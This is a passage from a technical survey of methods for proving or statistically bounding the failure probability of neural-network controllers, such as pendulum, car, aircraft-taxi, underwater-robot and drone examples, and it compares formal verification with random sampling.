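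The tests used networks with three layers of 64 units on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. On a four-core computer, the calculations took about 50 minutes for the pendulum, producing up to 225,000 boxes, and about 30 minutes for the pole. They covered only seven time steps, while training runs lasted up to 1,000.

These bounds remove a weakness of predictions based on cells. If $b_d$ is a proved upper bound for every starting state in cell $d$ and $o_d$ is the cell's operating probability, then

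$$p_H^{\text{op}} \le \sum_d o_d\, b_d,$$

however operation spreads scenarios within the cells.

The bound can still be far above the true probability. Bacci and Parker's follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), analysed a network that hits a ball to keep it bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular boxes, the bound on failure was 63 percent after 30 minutes. With octagons, which fit the true set of states more closely, it was 0 after 33 minutes. The octagon result proves that the controller never fails within the 20 steps in the model, so the entire 63 percent bound was overestimation. This resulted from combining rectangles with a shortcut that merges any box lying inside one already examined. Without the shortcut, rectangles gave a bound of 0.6 percent, but the calculation took 91 minutes.

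For a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, the proved upper bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps ranged from 62 percent after 29 minutes of computation to 3.1 percent after two and a half hours. About 100 random runs without a collision would give an upper limit near 3 percent, but that limit would apply to the probability averaged over starting states, while the proved bound holds even for the worst starting state.

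### Proofs for sampled starting states

Proving safety from one starting state is much easier than proving it for every state in a large region. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore sample starting states and attempt a proof for each. Their controllers steer a taxiing aircraft or a car from camera images, and they count leaving the lane as harm.

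The lighting and surroundings affect every image, and nobody has an equation for them. Ma and colleagues train a network to generate images from the vehicle's position and ten further numbers that stand for such variation. For each starting state, they try to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for $K$ steps, whatever values those ten numbers take. If they succeed for $V$ of $N$ independently drawn states, then with confidence $1-\delta$

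$$P(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \ge \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The result averages over starting states but takes the worst case over visual conditions. This suits a manufacturer that can record where its vehicles start but cannot list every kind of light and shadow. A starting state where the proof fails counts as unsafe, even though the vehicle might well stay in its lane.

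Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. At 95 percent confidence, the square-root error term is about 0.03, so if all 2,000 proofs succeeded, they would guarantee only a 97 percent probability of success. The exact binomial limit would give 99.85 percent from the same proofs. Under either bound, a failed proof counts the same as a failed run.

The proof also assumes that, for any real view, the image generator can produce an image within a set distance of it. Ma and colleagues trained the generator on 20,000 images for each simulated task, and it outputs 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images. If the training images include no wet roads with reflections, the generator may be unable to produce an image of one, and the proof would then not cover that road.

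*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to an underwater robot that docks in a cage. The method surrounds each sampled starting state with a small region to allow for sensor error, checks whether any state reachable from that region touches the cage, and weights the results by how often each starting state occurs in operation.

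An existing tool, POLAR, took an average of 128.5 seconds per starting state. A faster version took 6.7 seconds, which cut the time for 500 states from about 18 hours to about one. The faster version also gave tighter limits. With POLAR, errors built up so quickly that almost every starting region appeared unsafe.

Even the improved method produced a more pessimistic estimate than ordinary random runs. From some starting points, the calculated set of possible positions spread until it touched the cage while the robot was still clear of it. Some of the difference may reflect real danger from sensor errors that the random runs did not include, and some arises because the calculation overestimates the range of positions the robot could reach. Dong and colleagues used the proofs to choose where to start trials with the physical robot, because a crash could have damaged it.

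### Enclosing the safe and unsafe inputs

An upper bound alone does not show how much of it is due to real failures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability from both sides. They divide a network's inputs into boxes and try to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the proved safe boxes have a total probability of $S$ and the proved unsafe boxes a total of $U$, then

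$$S \le P(\text{safe}) \le 1 - U.$$

The gap between the two limits is the probability of the undecided boxes. At each stage, the method takes the most probable undecided box, samples points in it to find roughly where outputs change from safe to unsafe, and cuts the box along that boundary.

Li and colleagues tested nine networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. They bounded the probability of a safe output between 98.5 and 100 percent for the easiest network, and between 92.4 and 99.99 percent for the hardest. The calculations took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. On networks that land a rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units, the gap between the lower and upper bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. A gap of 65 points is nearly useless, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the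 method still performs worse as the number of inputs grows.

Sampling is far more efficient if the tester only wants the probability. By Okamoto's bound, about 142,000 random inputs estimate it to within one percentage point, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of a larger error. Running that many inputs takes little computation for networks this small, and for most purposes such confidence is as good as certainty. The boxes are more useful to someone who needs to know which inputs are safe, for example to restrict the machine to them or to rule out an attack. The ranges describe single outputs for normally distributed inputs, so a controller that acts many times in a row would need a further analysis of the whole run.

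### Proving one part and testing the rest

A tester can prove safety in one part of the domain and sample only the rest. If the rest has operating probability $r$ and its harmful-failure rate is at most $u$, the overall rate is at most $ru$. For example, if a proof covers 90 percent of operation, 30,000 harmless runs in the other 10 percent limit the overall rate to 0.001 percent. Sampling the whole domain would take 300,000 harmless runs for the same limit. A proof can also remove the main danger of importance sampling by showing that no failures lie outside the region where the tester concentrated the samples.

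*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines evidence in this way for systems with several components. The user states what each component must do and under which conditions, and supports each statement with simulated tests, a formal proof or an explicit assumption. The tool checks the proofs and calculates a guarantee for the whole system.

One example is automatic emergency braking. The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the middle of the three readings. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee their accuracy in certain conditions, such as when no rain or snow blocks the laser. If the radar and laser readings are both accurate, the middle reading must be accurate too, however badly the camera performs. This argument covered 35 percent of the scenarios without simulation or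 analysis of the camera's network, so all the testing could go to the other 65 percent.

After eight hours of simulation, the combined method showed with 99.8 percent confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59 percent of scenarios. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent at the same confidence, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

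In the other example, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and proofs and assumptions covered 53 percent of the scenarios. After eight hours, the guaranteed rate was 99.81 percent instead of 99.61 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence. The limit on failures fell by about half, roughly as the formula $ru$ predicts when only 47 percent of scenarios need testing.

The higher figures depend on assumptions that the tool does not test. Vin and colleagues assume that the sensor makers' guarantees are true and, in the car example, that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99 percent of the time. The result could be invalid if the guarantee for the laser is false. Their car proofs took a long time to write by hand, but the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. A separate program checks every step, so using AI does not make the drone proofs less reliable.

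### What each method needs to know

Random sampling treats the controller and the simulator as black boxes, so the same procedure works for a tiny network, a large vision model or a physical robot.

A proof requires a mathematical description of everything that affects the result. Bacci and Parker assume they know exactly how the machine responds to each command, and Dong and colleagues list the need for complete information as a limitation. Because a proof always concerns a model, someone must also show that the model matches the real machine. Simulated tests have the same problem, but a tester can avoid it by sampling runs of the real machine.

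A proof can allow for an inaccurate model by including the error among the disturbances. If the real machine never departs from the predicted motion by more than the allowed amount in any step, the proof applies to it too. But evidence for that limit comes from measurements, which are again a sample. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the tester wants at most 0.01 percent of runs to contain an error above the limit. By the rule for clean tests, this takes about 3 million independently sampled steps without an error above the limit. A direct test for harm would need the same number of steps, in 30,000 clean runs. But because the measurements describe the machine and not the network, the developer could reuse them in a new proof after retraining the controller, provided that the new controller keeps the machine within the conditions already measured.
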